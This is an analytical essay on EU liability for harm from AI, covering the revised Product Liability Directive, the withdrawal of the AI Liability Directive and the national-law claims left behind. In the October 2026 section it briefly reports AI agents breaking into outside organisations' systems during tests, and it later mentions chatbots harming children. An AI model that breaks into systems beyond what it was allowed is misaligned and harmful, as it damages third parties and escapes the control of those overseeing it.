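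Fairgrieve's forum discussed this idea in March 2022, six months before the Commission published its proposals. The question in BIICL's programme was whether courts should presume a defect after a regulatory breach, on the model of "follow-on" claims in competition law. In a follow-on claim, customers sue for their losses after a competition authority finds that a firm broke the law, for instance by fixing prices. The courts of that authority's country must accept its final finding. Mihail Danov, a competition lawyer at the University of Exeter, spoke about how such cases could inform product law, and Sarah Moore of the law firm Hausfeld and Noel Dilworth of Henderson Chambers commented. The programme doesn't list Fairgrieve as a speaker or include any conclusions.

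The revised directive adopts the presumption but not the follow-on model. The injured woman does not have to wait for a regulator to act, which helps her if the authority is slow or does not know about her robot. But the directive does not make a regulator's finding binding on the court. She has to demonstrate the breach herself, though an official investigation could be strong evidence, and the manufacturer can still try to show that the robot was safe. Under Article 7, a recall is only one of the circumstances a court weighs.

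A manufacturer that complies with every safety rule can still be liable. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The AI Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems exist partly to prevent injuries, so breaching one of them should often lead a court to presume a defect under the revised Product Liability Directive.

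The proposal relied much more heavily on the AI Act, because both its disclosure orders and its presumption against providers of high-risk systems depended on the Act's duties. Any delay to those duties would therefore have weakened the proposal.

Such a delay came in 2026. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, that would postpone the start to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The Council gave the amendments final approval in late June 2026 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Other parts of the Act went ahead, and authorities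 began enforcing it, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)).

The woman with the robot loses little from the delay. She cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk duties until they apply, but she can still point to other safety law, an obvious malfunction or the manufacturer's failure to disclose evidence. The rejected job applicant would have lost much more. She has no physical injury, so the revised directive does not help her, and the proposal would have given her no presumption against the software firm until the AI Act's duties on training data applied to its tool.

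## The withdrawal and the claims it leaves to national law

The proposal that might have helped the job applicant needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Neither adopted a position on it. They set it aside until they had finished the AI Act, and in July 2024 the European Commission sent them a version updated to match the Act. According to Parliament's record of the file, members did not plan to vote on the proposal until early 2026, and the Commission withdrew it before then. Some summaries mistakenly say that Parliament adopted the proposal in March 2024, probably because it voted on the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive that month.

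### How the negotiations failed

Fourteen governments gave their views in October 2024, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). France recalled that, at a meeting that May, most member states had expressed serious reservations about continuing the talks. It thought existing law was adequate for AI and that the proposal's many exceptions made it hard to read. Austria expected the proposal to bring victims only minimal relief.

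The Netherlands supported the directive's aims but thought the conditions for the presumption of causality would make things harder for Dutch claimants. Its example was a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have been faulty. The victim would have had to prove that the software was to blame before she could rely on the presumption.

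Other governments wanted changes that would have been hard to combine. Italy could accept the presumption if it did not become disguised strict liability, whereas Latvia wanted the Council to consider strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act bans. Denmark wanted to limit the whole directive to high-risk systems, but Belgium asked why victims of other systems should get less protection. Croatia was content with the presumption as it stood.

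Parliament was also divided. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who was drafting its position for the Legal Affairs Committee, wanted to continue. Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that in January 2025 Voss defended the directive as a way to bring 27 national liability laws together, though he would consider dropping it if it added no value. The Internal Market Committee, which had to give an opinion, called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and in May asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Nannini (2025) says in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that the Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on the rules, but he relies on a news site, so Parliament's record is the better evidence.

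By May, the Commission had already listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's reason, "no foreseeable agreement", and its promise to assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach.

On 7 April Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, asked the Commission for an updated proposal. According to Nannini, they recalled that negotiators had dropped key safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them.

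Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the withdrawal before the Legal Affairs Committee. Kroet reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that she said member states would have implemented a directive in different ways, and that the EU should fully apply the AI Act before proposing anything new. Her first point is a good criticism of the 2022 text, but it supports adopting a regulation, which she said she generally preferred, rather than having no common rules.

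The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October (*Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). Parliament could still have challenged it before the EU's Court of Justice. Cristina Frattone had predicted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that a challenge would probably fail unless the Commission had given inadequate reasons. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against bringing one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

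### Whether American pressure mattered

On the day the Commission adopted the work programme, US Vice President JD Vance attacked further AI regulation in a speech at a summit in Paris. EU officials denied that they were giving in to American pressure. Nannini doubts the denials because EU policy moved so quickly towards what the US government wanted. But the document he cites here dates from 2023, so it cannot show why the Commission acted in 2025.

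There are better reasons for suspicion. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had said it was interested in continuing work on the proposal, and Parliament had not yet drafted a position. The Commission gave up before anyone had tested whether a compromise was possible.

However, the governments' reservations of May 2024 came six months before the US election. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision but thinks the proposal's prospects were already poor. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped*, gives a reason from within the Commission: Virkkunen pushed strongly for the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify rules for businesses, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was not fully committed to defending it.

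Vance's speech is very unlikely to have caused a decision that the Commission adopted the same day. Earlier pressure might have made the Commission more willing to drop the proposal, but nobody has produced direct evidence of this, and opposition in the Council is enough to explain why the proposal was easy to drop.

### What now depends on national law

The revised Product Liability Directive covers many of the injuries that AI products may cause. Several kinds of claim fall outside it:

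- claims over discrimination, or over harm to privacy, reputation and other personal rights;
- claims for pure economic loss;
- claims for damage to property that its owner uses only for work, such as a dentist's X-ray machine;
- claims against deployers, such as the home-care company that ignored a warning about its robot.

For these, a victim needs a claim under national law or other EU law, without the help the proposal would have given her in proving many of them.

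How much a victim has lost through the directive's withdrawal depends on where she lives. In comments to the Council, the Czech Republic said its law makes a business liable without fault for some damage caused by its operations or by objects. A person hurt by the home-care company's robot might therefore not need to prove carelessness there. Croatia said its law presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. Italy said that under its general rules the injured person must prove every element of her claim.

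### The job applicant in France and Austria

The rejected job applicant still needs the scoring records that the employer and the software firm refuse to show her.

In France the applicant can ask a judge for evidence before she sues anyone. She needs a legitimate reason, and the documents must be indispensable and unavailable by other means. The judge has discretion, weighs the interests on both sides and can protect trade secrets. The order can cover the software firm as well as the employer, whether or not the tool counts as high-risk. The French government told the Council that French law already met most of the proposal's disclosure requirements, which seems right for this applicant.

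Austria generally doesn't allow people to collect evidence before a lawsuit. She would have to choose a defendant and sue with the little evidence she has. If she sued the wrong firm first, she most probably could not recover the costs of that case. Austria told the Council that the solution was a right to information in substantive law, not a new court procedure. The proposal would have given her a way to seek the records from either firm before suing, so its withdrawal hurts her more in Austria than in France.

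In both countries EU discrimination law still eases her burden of proof against the employer. Czechia asked in 2024 how the proposal's presumption would work alongside rules like these. The discrimination rules are much less useful against the software firm, because it never considered her for a job. She would probably have to bring an ordinary fault claim against the firm, with no EU presumption linking its poor training data to her score.

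Data protection law may give her some of the evidence. In *Schufa Holding* (2023) the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) it held that a person subject to such a decision can demand an explanation of how the system used her data to reach it. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. She would learn something about her own score, but probably not how the tool treated thousands of other women, which she may need to prove bias.

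Frattone calls earlier national rulings mixed. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit-scoring company keep its formula secret. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the Dutch state's automated system for choosing people to investigate for welfare fraud. The cases concerned different questions, so they don't prove that Dutch claimants would get more evidence than German ones. The German ruling also predates the EU's current data protection rules, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has probably weakened it.

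### A haulage firm that loses money

Suppose a container terminal uses an AI system to schedule its cranes. The developer installs a badly tested update, and the system stops the cranes for two days. A haulage firm has to pay drivers to wait and loses several jobs. It has no contract with the terminal or the developer, and nothing it owns is damaged.

The revised directive doesn't help a company with a purely financial loss. The company has no discrimination claim either, and data protection law protects people rather than companies.

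France's general fault rule covers financial loss as well as injury. The firm can use the same procedure as the job applicant to get the update records and find out whether the developer or the terminal was careless. It must then prove the fault, its loss and the causal link, though French judges can sometimes presume that link.

In Austria, the firm would have difficulty getting the records before suing. Even with the records, it might lose, because Austrian courts compensate purely financial loss outside a contract only in limited circumstances, for instance if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of loss. Croatia would be a better place to sue because its law counts lost profit as damage and presumes fault, although the firm would still have to prove causation.

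The proposal would have done little for this firm. Each country would still have decided which losses to compensate, so the main obstacle in Austria would have remained. Crane scheduling is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act. In that case, the firm could not have obtained a disclosure order, and the presumption of causality would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

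### Does the EU still need common rules?

Nannini argues that the withdrawal made business harder for European companies, although the Commission presented it as simplification. A start-up that sells across the EU faces 27 sets of rules on evidence, fault and causation, and large foreign companies can more easily afford the lawyers. The differences between France and Austria could matter a lot to a small firm, but they existed before 2025, and the proposal would have left most of them in place. Nannini's paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure what they cost.

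Frattone is more convincing when she argues that the withdrawal hurts victims more than companies, because victims lose the help with evidence and causation.

Rimkute, in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, thinks they may get much of it anyway. She starts from the EU principle of effectiveness, which forbids national courts to make it excessively difficult to enforce rights under EU law. In *Crehan* and *Manfredi*, the Court of Justice held that people harmed by a breach of EU competition rules must be able to claim damages, even though the EU had not harmonised the law on such claims. Rimkute applies the same reasoning to breaches of the AI Act.

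Rimkute then turns to *Sanofi Pasteur*, in which medical research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link between a vaccine and the patient's illness. The Court said that national rules must allow for circumstantial evidence. National courts already have ways to use it. A French court may presume causation after excluding every other plausible explanation, and German law sometimes presumes liability when a product raises the risk of a harm and that harm then occurs. She concludes that national courts will reach results similar to those the proposal intended.

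This could happen in some cases, but several steps in the argument are uncertain. EU competition rules give rights directly to individuals, and it is less clear that the AI Act does. *Sanofi Pasteur* also went against claimants on one point, because the Court rejected any rule that a fixed set of facts always proves causation. Judges may still infer causation, but this helps claimants less than a law requiring them to do so.

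The argument also depends on a breach of the AI Act, so it does little for the job applicant until the Act's delayed duties for recruitment tools apply. Rimkute argues that courts can draw conclusions against a party that withholds evidence, but this will not help an Austrian claimant who needs the evidence to decide whom to sue.

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, disagrees with both the Commission and those who wanted to save the 2022 text. Parliament published the study, which he wrote for its Legal Affairs Committee, on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal. He expects withdrawal alone to produce diverging national laws. Germany already had legislation on automated driving, and Italy was considering an AI bill. But he thinks adopting the proposal unchanged would have been worse, because courts would have avoided its complicated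 rules in favour of familiar national ones, and the directive would have made a better law harder to pass.

Bertolini does not think the revised Product Liability Directive is enough either. Victims brought few successful claims under the old directive, and the new one still requires a defect, keeps the development risk defence and excludes damage to the product itself. The last exclusion matters if the largest loss is the autonomous machine itself.

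He would place strict liability on one operator, the party that controls a high-risk system and profits from it. Victims would know whom to sue, and the operator could insure against the risk and include the cost in its prices. His second choice is a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems.

Strict liability would also cover patients injured by an AI system when nobody is at fault. Frattone warns that it could be disproportionate for ordinary users of high-risk systems, though Bertolini's focus on those who profit from a system would reduce that problem. The bigger obstacle is political, since the Council would not agree to a modest set of presumptions, and strict liability would require many of the same governments to accept a much larger change.

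Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, disagreed in April 2025, saying that product liability law and national tort law already gave consumers enough ways to claim. France's evidence rules support her view, but Austria's don't, at least for someone who cannot yet tell which firm was at fault. Czechia had argued more cautiously that it was hard to judge the need for special rules without any experience of such cases. That was reasonable in 2024, but the number of cases is a poor guide to that need if victims don't sue because they cannot get the evidence.

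### The dispute of October 2026

The question returned to Parliament after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. At a Dublin summit that October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Benifei answered that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims.

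On 22 October a plenary debate on global AI governance became partly an argument about the withdrawn directive. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a split within the majority that supports Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that people asking for more regulation were living on another planet. The Greens sided with the Socialists, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump.

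The centre-right was also divided. Voss, who belongs to the same group as Kokalari, used the debate to propose international inspections of AI with liability requirements.

Jozef Síkela, answering for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He described the Council's position fairly but left out Virkkunen's campaign for the withdrawal.

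Bringing back the 2022 text would do little for a company whose systems an AI agent has hacked. The company could have brought a fault claim, but a general-purpose model is not automatically a high-risk system, so the company might have had no right to a disclosure order. France complained in 2024 that the text left out the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a study for Parliament that September recommended including such models. Van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers testing and development, which would deal with incidents like this more directly.

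The liberal group, Renew, raised the issue again on 10 November. Hahn, who had defended the withdrawal, belongs to this group. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) recalls the Commission's promise to assess the need for a new proposal and says the assessment should consider how easily families can get redress when a child suffers harm. At the group's seminar, the Irish member Michael McNamara pointed out that parents may see what a chatbot told their child but will find it much harder to learn how the company designed it to respond to a lonely or distressed child.

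The revised Product Liability Directive should help some of these families, but only if the chatbot counts as defective and reached the market under the new rules. The Commission has not yet proposed a replacement for the withdrawn directive.
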